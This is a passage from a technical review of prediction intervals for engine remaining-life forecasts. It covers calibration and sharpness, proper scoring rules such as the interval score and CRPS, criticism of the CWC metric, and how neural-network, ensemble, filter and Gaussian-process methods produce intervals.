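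The exact numbers are uncertain because readings from one engine tend to share the same errors. For comparing methods, the sample size is therefore closer to six, the number of engines, than to the number of readings. All five methods made their largest errors on the same engine. Six engines are too few to distinguish 98% coverage from 94%, but chance is unlikely to explain coverage of 35%.

The pooled results also do not fit the results by phase. An average over phases must lie between the lowest and highest phase values, but dropout's pooled width of 70.6 °C is greater than its width in any phase. For LUBE and the constant-width method, the pooled width is smaller than in any phase. Pooled coverage is also lower than in any phase for these two methods and for MVE. A method with one constant width should not have a width of 32.2 °C overall and more than 37 °C in every phase, so perhaps the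 researchers fitted separate models for each phase. The ensemble's pooled row is nearly identical to its climb row, which looks like a copying error, so the estimate of 29 °C may apply only to climb. Outsiders cannot check these explanations because the data are not public.

### Whether calibration and sharpness conflict

Calibration means that an interval's coverage agrees with its stated level, so a 95% interval that covers 100% of outcomes is miscalibrated. Barry-Straume and colleagues equate calibration with high coverage when they conclude that their results "reveal a clear trade-off between calibration (high coverage) and sharpness (narrow intervals)". Widening an interval can only increase its coverage, but the dropout and MVE results show that intervals can be much narrower at the same coverage.

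In theory there is no conflict at all, provided that the forecaster's information is fixed. The economist Alexander Tsyplakov proved a precise version of the sharpness principle in 2011, and Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, gives a short proof. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Fix the information, such as an engine's sensor record, and let G be the true distribution of the failure time given that information. G is auto-calibrated.
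2. Penalize forecasts with a proper score, whose expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. No forecast based on the same information can then have a lower average penalty than G.
3. For an auto-calibrated forecast, outcomes behave like random draws from the forecast. Its average penalty therefore equals the average of a quantity called entropy, which the analyst can calculate from the forecast alone. Entropy is lower for more concentrated distributions, so it measures sharpness.
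4. It follows that no auto-calibrated forecast based on the same information is sharper on average than G.

The proof requires auto-calibration, and a flat PIT histogram is not enough. Gneiting and colleagues themselves gave a counterexample, which can be applied to engines. Suppose half of the engines fail around their predicted date with a standard deviation of 20 cycles and the other half with a standard deviation of 5, and the forecaster knows which are which. The correct 90% intervals are 65.8 and 16.4 cycles wide, an average of 41.1. A rival forecaster uses an equal mixture of normal distributions with standard deviations 20 and 10 for the first group, and 10 and 5 for the second. The rival's intervals are 52.3 and 26.2 cycles wide, an average of 39.2, and the pooled histogram is exactly flat. But the rival gains this sharpness by being overconfident about the less predictable engines,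 19% of which fail outside their intervals, against 1% of the others.

The choice of entropy also matters, because the result does not hold for the average width of 90% intervals. Suppose 92% of engines have lives distributed N(100, 5), and the remaining 8% come from a suspect batch with lives distributed N(100, 30). A forecaster who knows each engine's batch gives intervals 16.4 cycles wide for the first group and 98.7 for the suspect batch, an average of 23.0. A forecaster who ignores the batch gives every engine an interval of about 90 to 110, which is 20.1 cycles wide. Both forecasts are auto-calibrated and cover 90% of engines overall, but the narrower one is worse, because about 37% of the suspect engines fail before its lower bound instead of the nominal 5%.

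The two forecasts also have the same average variance, so variance would not reveal the difference either. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) questions the use of variance as a measure of sharpness, and this example supports that concern. Gneiting and colleagues advise plotting the full distribution of interval widths, because the average is not enough when widths vary from case to case.

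In practice, a conflict between calibration and sharpness must therefore have a source other than the information itself, such as a model that uses the information badly. Pohle considers an outcome made up of a signal and an unpredictable part, each with variance 1, where the forecaster sees the signal only with added noise. If the noise has variance 2, using the noisy reading as the forecast gives a mean squared error of 3, compared with 2 when the reading is ignored. Shrinking the reading to a third of its value, which allows correctly for the noise, lowers the error to 1.67.

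To make that correction, the forecaster has to know how noisy the reading is, but can only estimate this roughly from scarce data. The previous section's plug-in bounds, calculated from ten lifetimes, were too late because they treated similarly rough estimates as exact. To stay calibrated, a forecaster with few failures to learn from has to issue wider intervals, and more data would allow narrower ones.

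Choosing a higher level gives a wider interval that covers more outcomes, but it does not trade sharpness for calibration, because the predictive distribution stays the same. For example, Engine A's 90% interval runs from 42 to 58 cycles and its 99% interval from 37 to 63, and both come from the same distribution.

Poor calibration and poor sharpness may tend to go together. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) points out that a forecast based on a weak signal can be perfectly calibrated, so the two properties are logically independent. In imperfectly trained classifiers (models that assign cases to categories), however, weak discrimination and miscalibration often occur together. This observation is about classifiers, but dropout shows a similar pattern, with wide intervals and poor takeoff coverage.

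### Objections to the principle

Mitchell and Wallis, in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, called the simulation with four forecasters an "insecure foundation" because it is unrealistic for time-series forecasts. According to Pohle, they argued that evaluators should test PIT values for independence as well as uniformity, and that the simulation would then be irrelevant in a proper time-series setting. This is a reasonable reply for inflation or wind speed, where each outcome carries information about the next. It helps less with a fleet, because if harsh-duty and mild-duty engines in the two-duty example appear in random order, the PIT values of the forecaster who ignores duty are independent as well as uniform.

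In *Evaluating density forecasts: a comment*, Tsyplakov (2011) defended a more general framework against Mitchell and Wallis. Pohle reports that Tsyplakov showed the combined test identifies the ideal forecast only if the forecaster's information is limited to the series' own past. This condition fails for an engine forecaster who also has sensor readings or duty records.

Tsyplakov raised a practical objection that seems more serious. Real forecasts are never perfectly auto-calibrated, and the principle does not specify how much miscalibration to accept in return for a large gain in sharpness. Among the turbine methods, constant-width intervals covered 94% of outcomes at a width of 32.2 °C, and MVE intervals covered 96% at a width of 37.1 °C. Neither matches the 95% target exactly, so a strict reading of the principle gives no ranking of them.

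Pohle's answer is to replace sharpness with *resolution*, which measures how much a forecast would reduce the average penalty if a user corrected its systematic errors. The average penalty then splits into three parts:

average penalty = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty here is the penalty for a correct forecast that uses no information about the individual case. Resolution measures the useful information in a forecast, even a badly calibrated one. In Pohle's extreme example, a forecaster who always reverses the sign of a perfect signal has the same resolution as one who reports it correctly, because a user who noticed the mistake could undo it. The turbine ensemble is a less extreme case, since its predictions are accurate and a user could widen its intervals. But resolution is hard to estimate for whole distributions, and Pohle accepts that sharpness remains useful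 because it is easy to measure.

Barry-Straume and colleagues write that people facing worst-case scenarios in high-risk engineering may not want the narrowest possible intervals. A 99% interval meets that need better than a 95% interval with an unknown amount of extra width, because the unknown width prevents the user from telling how likely a failure outside the interval is.

Doubt about the value of sharpness is more convincing when it concerns which bound of the interval to tighten. An operator who acts on the lower bound gains nothing from an earlier upper bound. For that operator, the lower bound should be as late as possible without more failures occurring before it than the stated rate, both across the fleet and among the engines with the hardest duty.

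## How interval forecasts are scored

Coverage and width can rank two methods in opposite orders, so evaluators often want a single score that combines them. Several of the scores in use are seriously flawed because a forecaster can improve the result by reporting an interval they do not believe.

### One engine scored by hand

The two basic measures are averages over n units. If unit i fails at time yᵢ and its interval runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

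PICP = (1/n) · Σ 1{lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ}

MPIW = (1/n) · Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. PICP, the prediction interval coverage probability, is just the measured coverage, and MPIW is the mean prediction interval width. Neither depends on how far a failure falls outside its interval.

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, does take that distance into account. At a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

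interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from the failure to the interval)

where the distance is zero for a failure inside the interval. Lower scores are better. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so missing by one cycle costs as much as 20 cycles of width.

Suppose two forecasters predict the life of the same engine with normal distributions that have a mean of 50 cycles but standard deviations of 5 and 20, as for engines A and B earlier. Their 90% intervals are about 42 to 58 and 17 to 83. The engine fails at cycle 40. The narrow interval misses by two cycles and scores 16 + 20 × 2 = 56. The wide interval contains the failure and scores its width, 66. The narrow interval has the lower, and therefore better, score despite the miss. If the engine had failed one cycle earlier, the narrow interval would have scored 76, which is worse than the wide interval's 66.

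*Pinball loss* scores a single bound. If q is the time by which the forecaster gives the engine a probability τ of failing, the loss is

(1 − τ) · (q − y) if the engine fails before q, and τ · (y − q) if it fails later.

For a 95% lower bound, τ is 0.05, so the pinball loss for a failure before the bound is 19 times the loss for a failure the same number of cycles after it. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the interval's two bounds, multiplied by 2/α.

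The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) judges the whole predictive distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The continuous ranked probability score equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all values of τ. For a forecast of a single failure time, it is the absolute error, which would be 10 cycles here.

| Measure | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Failure inside the 90% interval | No | Yes |
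| Width of the interval | 16 | 66 |
| Pinball loss, lower bound | 1.90 | 1.15 |
| Pinball loss, upper bound | 0.90 | 2.15 |
| Interval score | 56 | 66 |
| CRPS | 7.3 | 6.6 |

The narrow forecast does better on the interval score, while the wide one does better on CRPS and the loss for the lower bound. An operator who acts only on the lower bound should use the loss for that bound, because the interval score also penalises the wide forecast for its late upper bound. A single failure gives little evidence about which forecast is better, so evaluators compare average scores over many units.

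A weighted average of interval scores can approximate CRPS when a forecast gives only a few intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes such an average for COVID-19 forecasts, each consisting of a median and eleven intervals. In the paper's example, the average nearly matched CRPS except in the extreme upper tail.

### Why a score has to be proper

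The interval score is proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, moving the lower bound of a 90% interval one cycle later always takes 1 off the score for width, but adds 20 if the engine fails before the new bound. The move therefore lowers the expected score only while the probability of such a failure is below 1 in 20. The best lower bound is the time by which the forecaster gives the engine a 5% chance of failing. By the same reasoning, the best upper bound leaves a 5% chance of failure after it.

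A rule that subtracts points for width and adds points for coverage can lead a forecaster to drop the interval for the engine whose life is least predictable. Suppose the rule subtracts 0.02 points per cycle of width and adds 1 point whenever the interval contains the failure. If the forecaster believes the narrow distribution, the best interval has about 90% coverage. If the forecaster believes the wide one, the 90% interval loses 1.32 points for its width and gains only 0.9 on average, so it is better to report a single date and score zero. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) call this failure Casella's paradox in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*.

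Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that the interval score is essentially the only proper score for equal-tailed intervals that treats early and late misses alike and is unchanged when all times shift equally. An evaluator can drop the requirement to treat both kinds of miss alike, which is odd for a safety-critical part. Any positive weights on the two pinball losses keep the score proper, so the lower bound could count ten times as much as the upper.

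### The dispute over the coverage width-based criterion

Engineers often use the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which comes from work on neural networks by Abbas Khosravi and others. In *Developing a Robust Prediction Interval Based Criterion for Neural Network Model Selection*, Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton (2010) wanted to choose networks by the quality of their intervals rather than by measures of point error such as root-mean-square error, which give no information about an interval. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) then proposed interval-based measures to compare four methods objectively in *Comprehensive Review of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances*.

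In the common form of CWC, P* is the target coverage and η a positive constant that the user chooses:

CWC = MPIW if PICP ≥ P*

CWC = MPIW · (1 + exp[−η · (PICP − P*)]) if PICP < P*.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, objected that CWC is not proper and gave a counterexample. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and cluster near the two ends. The correct 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, and its CWC is its width, 0.966. A second forecast is chosen at random, giving the full range from 0 to 1 in 90% of cases and the single value 0.5 in the other 10%. It also has 90% coverage, but its average width is only 0.9, so it gets a lower, and so better, CWC even though it is uninformative. The interval score ranks them the other way, with about 0.98 for the correct interval and 1.65 for the random forecast, because the single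 value usually misses by a long way.

CWC can also reward the wrong forecasts when failure times don't cluster at two extremes, as few do. It gives a better score to the forecaster in the previous section who was overconfident about the less predictable half of the engines, because that forecaster's intervals had the same overall coverage as the correct ones and a smaller average width. The interval score is better for the correct forecasts, averaging 51.6 compared with 57.3 for the overconfident forecaster's.

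Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in *Closure to the Discussion*, analysing how CWC had affected the intervals in their earlier papers and discussing other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. The counterexample follows from arithmetic, so the open question is how much CWC distorts comparisons in practice.

Barry-Straume and colleagues used CWC in 2026 to rank the five turbine-temperature methods, and their results show a second problem.

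| Method | Coverage (target 95%) | Mean width (°C) | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVE | 96% | 37.1 | 37.14 |
| LUBE | 98% | 39.7 | 39.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 70.6 | 70.60 |
| Constant width ("delta") | 94% | 32.2 | 86.85 |
| Ensemble ("bootstrap") | 35% | 6.8 | 7.79 × 10¹³ |

CWC ranks the constant-width method below dropout, whose intervals are more than twice as wide, because the constant-width intervals fall one percentage point short of the 95% coverage target. Six test engines are too few to establish a shortfall that small. The score equals the width at exactly 95% coverage but is at least double the width at any coverage just below that. The printed values imply that η was about 50, which makes the penalty at 94% roughly 2.7 times the width. If the errors were roughly normal, widening the constant-width intervals to about 34 °C would have brought their coverage to 95% and moved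 the method from fourth place to first.

The interval score would have avoided the jump. It is never lower than the average width, so dropout would score at least 70.6. If the errors are again assumed to be roughly normal, the constant-width method would score about 40 and the ensemble about 130. The ensemble would still come last, but by a margin readers can interpret.

Barry-Straume and colleagues trained one of their networks, LUBE, on something very close to the interval score. The network minimizes the average width plus a constant times the average distance of the misses. This is exactly the interval score if the constant is 2/α, although they call this kind of objective "non-proper". They set the constant at 75, with room to retune it, whereas a 95% interval requires 40. A constant of 75 is correct for a 97.3% interval, which may explain why LUBE covered 98% of the temperatures.

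### Whether to score intervals at all

Askanazi and colleagues argue that forecasters might do better to abandon intervals. They consider an evaluator who receives two series of 90% intervals without knowing how either forecaster divided the remaining 10% above and below the interval. If both series are calibrated, the evaluator can prefer the series with shorter intervals. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a score that is lowest for the shortest calibrated interval and requires no knowledge of the true distribution. None of the popular scores they examine meets both requirements in general.

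Even the interval score can favour a longer interval with worse coverage. In an example from Askanazi and colleagues, outcomes are most likely near zero and become steadily less likely at higher values. The shortest interval that covers 75% of outcomes starts at zero and has a length of 0.13. A second forecaster's interval has a length of 0.19 and covers only 70%, yet its expected interval score is better, 0.26 against 0.29. This happens because the interval score favours equal-tailed intervals, and the second forecaster was trying to produce one, though imperfectly. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters should publish full distributions, for which proper scores are available.

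In reply, Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the problem Askanazi and colleagues posed has no solution for many realistic classes of distributions. Suppose one distribution gives an engine a 90% chance of failing at some point in the next 100 cycles, spread evenly, and a 10% chance of failing between cycles 200 and 500. A second distribution spreads the 90% evenly over 200 cycles and is otherwise the same. The argument then runs as follows:

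1. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 100 for the first distribution and 0 to 200 for the second. For any mixture of the two distributions, it is 0 to 200.
2. A suitable score would have to prefer 0 to 100 under the first distribution and 0 to 200 under the second.
3. The expected difference between the two intervals' scores changes in a straight line as the mixture moves from the first distribution to the second, so for some mixture it is zero.
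4. The two intervals then tie, although only 0 to 200 is correct. No score can therefore single out the shortest interval in every case.

It is not yet known whether such a score exists for mixtures of normal distributions. Brehmer and Gneiting still recommend equal-tailed intervals with the interval score, while agreeing that full distributions are the "gold standard".

Their answer seems sufficient for failure prediction, because the difficulty arises only if the evaluator does not know which bounds the forecaster was asked for, and an airline buying forecasts can specify them. A full distribution is still more useful, because the operator can read the probability of failure by any date from it. Askanazi and colleagues suggest scoring it by the logarithm of the probability density at the actual outcome. The penalty has no limit if the forecaster treated that outcome as impossible, so a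 safety analyst may well prefer this score to CRPS, which, as Bracher and colleagues note, can seem to penalize such a mistake too lightly.

Close to failure, correct intervals can look miscalibrated because cycles are whole numbers. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example that fits an engine with 0, 1, 2 or 3 cycles left, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 are all correct equal-tailed 80% intervals. Their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, and all four have the same expected interval score.

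### Measures made for prognostics

Much of the work on C-MAPSS uses an asymmetric score for point forecasts, usually called the PHM08 score after a 2008 prognostics competition. If d is the predicted remaining life minus the true one, the score is

exp(−d/13) − 1 for early predictions (d < 0), and exp(d/10) − 1 for late ones.

A prediction that is 20 cycles early scores 3.7, one that is 20 cycles late scores 6.4, and one that is 50 cycles late scores 147. Penalizing late predictions more heavily suits safety-critical machines, but the penalty grows exponentially with the error, so a few engines can dominate the result. *Novel Metrics to Evaluate Probabilistic Remaining Useful Life Prognostics* (de Pater and Mitici, 2022) reports an average score of 2.78 for the 100 test engines in FD001, with 15% of the total coming from one engine whose prediction was 37.5 flights late. The score also does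 not account for the spread of the forecast.

Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010), in *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, wanted to know how early in a unit's life its forecasts become good enough to act on. Forecasts get easier as failure approaches, so an average over the whole life hides this. Their *prognostic horizon* is the time between the first sufficiently accurate forecast and the failure. A forecast qualifies if it puts at least a probability β within a tolerance around the true failure time, and the tolerance is a fraction α of the unit's total life. *Alpha-lambda accuracy* applies a stricter test at a chosen point, a fraction λ of the way from the first forecast to the failure. There the tolerance is a fraction α of the remaining life, so it shrinks as failure approaches. (This α has nothing to do with the nominal level.)

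Suppose an engine fails at cycle 200 and its forecasts begin at cycle 100, with α at 10% and β at 50%. At cycle 150, the narrow and wide forecasts from the start of this section both have the correct mean of 50 remaining cycles. The horizon allows an error of 20 cycles. The narrow forecast puts nearly all its probability within that tolerance and the wide one puts 68% there, so both qualify. If neither qualified earlier, both have a horizon of 50 cycles. Alpha-lambda accuracy at the halfway point allows an error of only 5 cycles. The narrow forecast passes because 68% of its probability is within that tolerance, and the wide one fails because only 20% is.

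These measures help planners assess lead time, but they are poor tests of whether a forecaster reports uncertainty honestly. If the wide distribution is correct, a forecaster who reports it can never pass the alpha-lambda test, whereas one who claims that the engine will certainly last 50 more cycles passes about one time in five. The measures also require a series of forecasts for each unit, and the C-MAPSS test engines allow only one each.

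De Pater and Mitici therefore proposed measures that work with a single forecast per engine. Their *α-coverage* is the coverage of the central interval at level α, where α now stands for the nominal level. They plot it for every level from 0 to 100%, and the *reliability score* is the area between this curve and the line of perfect calibration. A score of 0.07 means coverage differs from the nominal level by 7 percentage points on average. They split the score into one part for over-coverage and one for under-coverage. They tested a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout on the four C-MAPSS subsets.

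| Subset | CRPS (flights) | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean width of 95% intervals (flights) | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 6.97 | 60% | 95% | 48.0 | 0.074, mostly too much coverage |
| FD002 | 8.44 | 40% | 83% | 38.0 | 0.078, mostly too little |
| FD003 | 6.56 | 53% | 93% | 44.7 | 0.035, mostly too much |
| FD004 | 10.09 | 44% | 81% | 43.8 | 0.065, mostly too little |

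The abstract's description of these forecasts as "accurate, reliable and sharp" is too generous. In the two subsets with six operating conditions, the 95% intervals missed 17% and 19% of the engines, and de Pater and Mitici themselves call the sharpness low. FD001 and FD002 have almost equal reliability scores, although the errors in FD002 are much more dangerous, so the split of the score matters more than its total. A good reliability score, like a flat PIT histogram, does not show that a forecast is informative.

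De Pater and Mitici also propose a weighted CRPS for safety-critical parts. It multiplies the part of the integral after the failure by 1.5 and the part before it by 0.5, so that overestimates of remaining life are penalized more heavily. This makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes that the engine has a 5% chance of failing by some date gets the best expected score by reporting about 14%. The distortion is on the cautious side, but a reported 14% no longer means a 14% chance of failure. Putting extra weight on the pinball losses for early bounds would serve the same purpose and keep the score proper.

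### How many engines a measured coverage needs

Measured coverage is a proportion, so chance alone moves it. If the true coverage is p and the n test engines are independent, its standard error is

√(p · (1 − p) / n).

When a perfectly calibrated method's 90% intervals are tested on 100 engines, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points, so the measured coverage will usually fall between 84% and 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many engines.

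In the dropout results, coverage of the 50% intervals has a standard error of 5 points for 100 engines, so the 53% in FD003 is no evidence of a fault and the 60% in FD001 is only weak evidence. Coverage of the 95% intervals was 83% in FD002 and 81% in FD004. Each of these datasets has about 250 engines, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain shortfalls of 12 and 14 points.

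Bounds on rare early failures are much harder to check. If a 99% lower bound is correct, about one engine in 100 should fail before it. If the true rate is 2%, twice what the bound allows, a test of 100 engines still has a 40% chance of showing at most one early failure.

Researchers often enlarge the test set by cutting each engine's record into many overlapping windows and making a forecast from each. A hundred engines with 100 windows each give 10,000 forecasts, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But if an engine wears unusually fast, its failure time tends to fall outside the interval in window after window. If the correlation between hits and misses on the same engine is 0.5, the 10,000 forecasts carry as much information about coverage as 198 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.1 points. More windows would hardly help, because even an unlimited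 number from these engines would be equivalent to only 200 independent forecasts.

The same dependence affects comparisons between methods. According to Bracher and colleagues, the Diebold–Mariano test, the most common test for a difference in average scores, has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many related series. A simple precaution is to average each method's score within each engine and then compare the methods engine by engine, so that 100 engines count as 100 observations however many windows they supply.

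## How models produce prediction intervals

Every method of producing a prediction interval widens the interval to account for some sources of uncertainty and leaves out others. The first section listed four sources: the present state of the part, its future load, the model and the prediction method. If a method leaves out a large source, its intervals will be too narrow, however sophisticated it is otherwise.

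### Physical models run to the failure threshold

When engineers can describe degradation with an equation, as they can for a growing crack, the forecast has two stages. The first estimates the part's present health with a filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new sensor reading. Suppose the model predicts a health of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and a sensor reads 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The Kalman filter, the usual choice for linear models with normally distributed noise, weights each value by the inverse of its variance, which gives an estimate of 0.574 with a standard deviation of 0.024. For other models, engineers often use a particle filter, which keeps thousands of possible health states and gives more weight to those that better match the latest reading.

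Papers often describe filters as forecasting methods, but a filter estimates only the present state, as Sankararaman and Goebel point out. Ochella, Dinmohammadi and Shafiee (2024), in *Bayesian neural networks for uncertainty quantification in remaining useful life prediction*, say the same. The forecast comes from the second stage:

1. Draw a health state from the filter's result, and draw a future load and values for the model's parameters from their own distributions.
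2. Run the model forward until health crosses the failure threshold, and record the cycle.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The recorded cycles form the predictive distribution, and their 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of a 90% interval.

Sankararaman and Goebel ran this procedure 5,000 times on their linear model, x(k+1) = a · x(k) + b. Initial health had a mean of 975 and a standard deviation of 50, the load, a, ranged from 0.990 to 0.993, and the threshold was about 50. The load alone accounted for 92% of the variance in remaining life. Present health accounted for less than 3%, so measuring it with better sensors would hardly narrow the interval in this example.

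The same model shows why remaining life is not normally distributed. Applying the rule n times gives

x(n) = aⁿ · x(0) + b · (1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

If r is the remaining life, health equals the threshold l after r cycles, so

x(0) = [l − b · (1 + a + … + aʳ⁻¹)] / aʳ.

Suppose x(0) is normally distributed and everything else is known. Then r is normally distributed only if it is a linear function of x(0). The relationship is not linear, because r appears as an exponent and sets the number of terms in the sum.

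The error can be large in the tail that matters for safety. The invented part from the first section, with a at 0.98, b at 0 and a threshold of 0.37, has a median remaining life of 49 cycles if its present health is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 5th percentile is 8.9 cycles below the median and the 95th is only 7.5 above it, so the early tail is longer. A normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation would give a 99.9% lower bound of 33.5 cycles. The true chance of failure before then is 0.33%, more than three times the 0.1% that the bound implies.

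Uncertainty about the load instead stretches the late side of the distribution, as the example in the first section showed. Some distributions have several peaks. Sankararaman and Goebel show one for a drone's power system under random loads, with a separate peak for early failure.

Physical models can represent all four sources of uncertainty, but only if the analyst supplies a distribution for each. Analysts guess future loads from experience and seldom allow for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. The number of runs also limits precision. With 5,000 runs, only about 50 fall before the 1% point of the distribution, so the estimated probability of failure before that point has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points.

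### Intervals from past errors

The simplest way to add a prediction interval to any existing model is to use its past errors. The analyst forecasts the lives of held-out units, collects the errors and adds their 5th and 95th percentiles to each new forecast. *pintervals* (2026), an R package, offers two versions of this method, one that resamples the observed errors and one that assumes a distribution for them. It also offers conformal prediction, which adds a coverage guarantee and is the subject of the next section.

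An interval built from past errors on held-out data reflects every source of uncertainty in that data, including faults in the model, but it has the same width for every unit. Suppose that half of the forecasts are for young engines, where the errors have a standard deviation of 15 cycles, and half are for engines near failure, where the standard deviation is 3. An interval of ±19 cycles covers 90% overall, but only 80% of the young engines and nearly all of those near failure. For an engine with ten cycles left, the interval's lower bound is zero.

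Using percentage errors only partly helps. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) builds its intervals from relative errors on held-out data. The median test error was 3.6%, but the largest was 425%. For fatigue lives between a thousand and a million cycles, the largest error was under 18%, so an interval width set by a single percentage would not suit both this range and the rest.

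### Networks that output a mean and a variance

A neural network can learn a different width for each unit if it has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimizes the average of

ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

where y is the true remaining life. A large σ makes the second term small but raises the first. Among engines with the same readings, the best σ² is the average squared error, so the network learns to give wide intervals where its training errors were large.

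This method represents the scatter of outcomes among similar engines, including the effects of sensor noise and any variation in future loads found in the training data. It treats the network's weights as certain and learns σ from errors on the training engines, which are often smaller than errors on new ones. If the typical error is 5 cycles on training engines and 12 on new ones, a 90% interval covers only about half of the outcomes for new engines.

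The formula also gives errors in the mean little weight when σ is large, so training can do little to improve predictions for the engines that are hardest to predict. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that such training tends to produce variances that are too small and less accurate means.

These faults do not always show in the results. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports that 95% intervals with a learned noise variance covered 93.5% to 95.2% of outcomes on the C-MAPSS data. It presents calibrated intervals as new in research on these engines, but de Pater and Mitici had already reported 95% and 93% coverage on two of the C-MAPSS subsets in 2022.

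### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Limited training data leave a network's weights uncertain, and several methods try to measure how this uncertainty affects predictions. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Calculating the correct distribution is impossible for a large network, so variational inference approximates it with the closest match from a simpler family, usually independent normal distributions. *Predicting Remaining Useful Life with Sparse Measurement Data* (Karlsson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the distance between this approximation and the correct distribution remains unknown.

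Monte Carlo dropout is much simpler, because many networks already use dropout in training to prevent overfitting. The method keeps dropout on after training, runs the network perhaps 100 times on the same input, and uses the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty.

The user chooses the dropout rate, which largely determines the interval's width. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou (2024), in *Uncertainty in Aircraft Turbofan Engine Prognostics on the C-MAPSS Dataset*, tried three rates on the same data. The area between the interval's bounds, weighted towards late life, was 1.7 times as large at a rate of 0.6 as at 0.3, and 4.3 times as large at 0.9. If a layer adds up its neurons' outputs, dropout at rate p gives the sum a standard deviation proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), which implies similar ratios of 1.9 and 4.6. The width therefore seems to depend more on the chosen rate than on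 the engine data.

Their forecasts had implausibly low average errors of 1.2 to 1.6 cycles. The network received each engine's whole record, with the last reading repeated after failure to fill the remaining space, so the input probably revealed when the engine failed. This does not affect the point about dropout rates. A stronger objection to that point is that users can tune the rate on data set aside from training, as Basora and colleagues did, instead of choosing it arbitrarily.

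In the full form of a deep ensemble, each separately trained network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the ensemble's variance is

average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

The noise term represents the scatter of outcomes, and the disagreement among networks represents uncertainty about the weights. Some users train networks that output only a single value, which leaves out the noise term.

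Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 15 cycles and the disagreement between networks has a standard deviation of 4 cycles. The full 95% interval is ±30 cycles. Without the noise term, the interval is ±8 cycles and covers about 39% of failures, even if the disagreement correctly measures the error in the ensemble's mean. This is the earlier mistake of using a confidence interval for the mean as a prediction interval for one unit. More training data would again reduce coverage, because the networks would agree more closely. The missing noise term probably explains why the turbine-temperature ensemble of Barry-Straume and colleagues covered only 35% of readings.

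Dropout without a noise term has the same defect. In Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou's test, the dropout intervals kept about the same width throughout an engine's life, although an engine's future is much less uncertain with ten cycles left than with 150. Ochella and colleagues similarly criticize studies that run a model many times, 50 in one case, and treat the scatter of the results as the full uncertainty.

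Even a complete ensemble can miss errors that all of its networks share. If the training data contain no fan faults, every network may make the same error when a fan fault occurs, and their agreement would not reveal it.

### Estimating the bounds directly

Quantile regression does not assume a distribution for failure times. It trains a network to minimize the pinball loss for the chosen bounds, for example with τ at 0.05 and 0.95. The loss at τ = 0.05 is lowest when 5% of failures come before the lower bound, whatever the shape of the distribution, so skewed lifetimes cause no special difficulty. However, the method needs a lot of data. Among 100 engines run to failure, about five fail before a correct 95% lower bound and one before a 99% bound, and the network has to learn from those few how the bound varies with the sensor readings. Bounds fitted separately can also cross, so that the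 lower one comes after the upper one.

Lower–upper bound estimation trains both limits of the interval together. Coverage is hard to train on directly because it changes in jumps, and standard training needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the model's weights. Barry-Straume and colleagues penalized the distance by which observed values fell outside the interval, which does respond to such changes.

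Both methods represent the scatter in the training data but not uncertainty about the weights, so they can be overconfident for the same reason as networks that predict a mean and a variance. They also give only the requested bounds, not a full distribution.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process forecast is based on the assumption that engines with similar readings have similar remaining lives. A formula called the kernel defines how similar two sets of readings are. Suppose an analyst's initial uncertainty about expected life has a standard deviation of 30 cycles, and individual engines vary around that expected life with a standard deviation of 10 cycles. The forecast for a new engine then has a standard deviation of 31.6 cycles. After one observed failure, this falls to 13.8 for an engine with readings identical to the failed engine's and to 28.2 for one with a similarity of 0.5,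 but stays at 31.6 for one with a similarity of zero.

So the interval widens when an engine is unlike those in the training data, as a safety engineer would want. This works only if the kernel measures the right kind of similarity. A new fault that barely changes the chosen sensor readings would not widen the interval. The standard version also gives every forecast a normal distribution, which has the problems described above.

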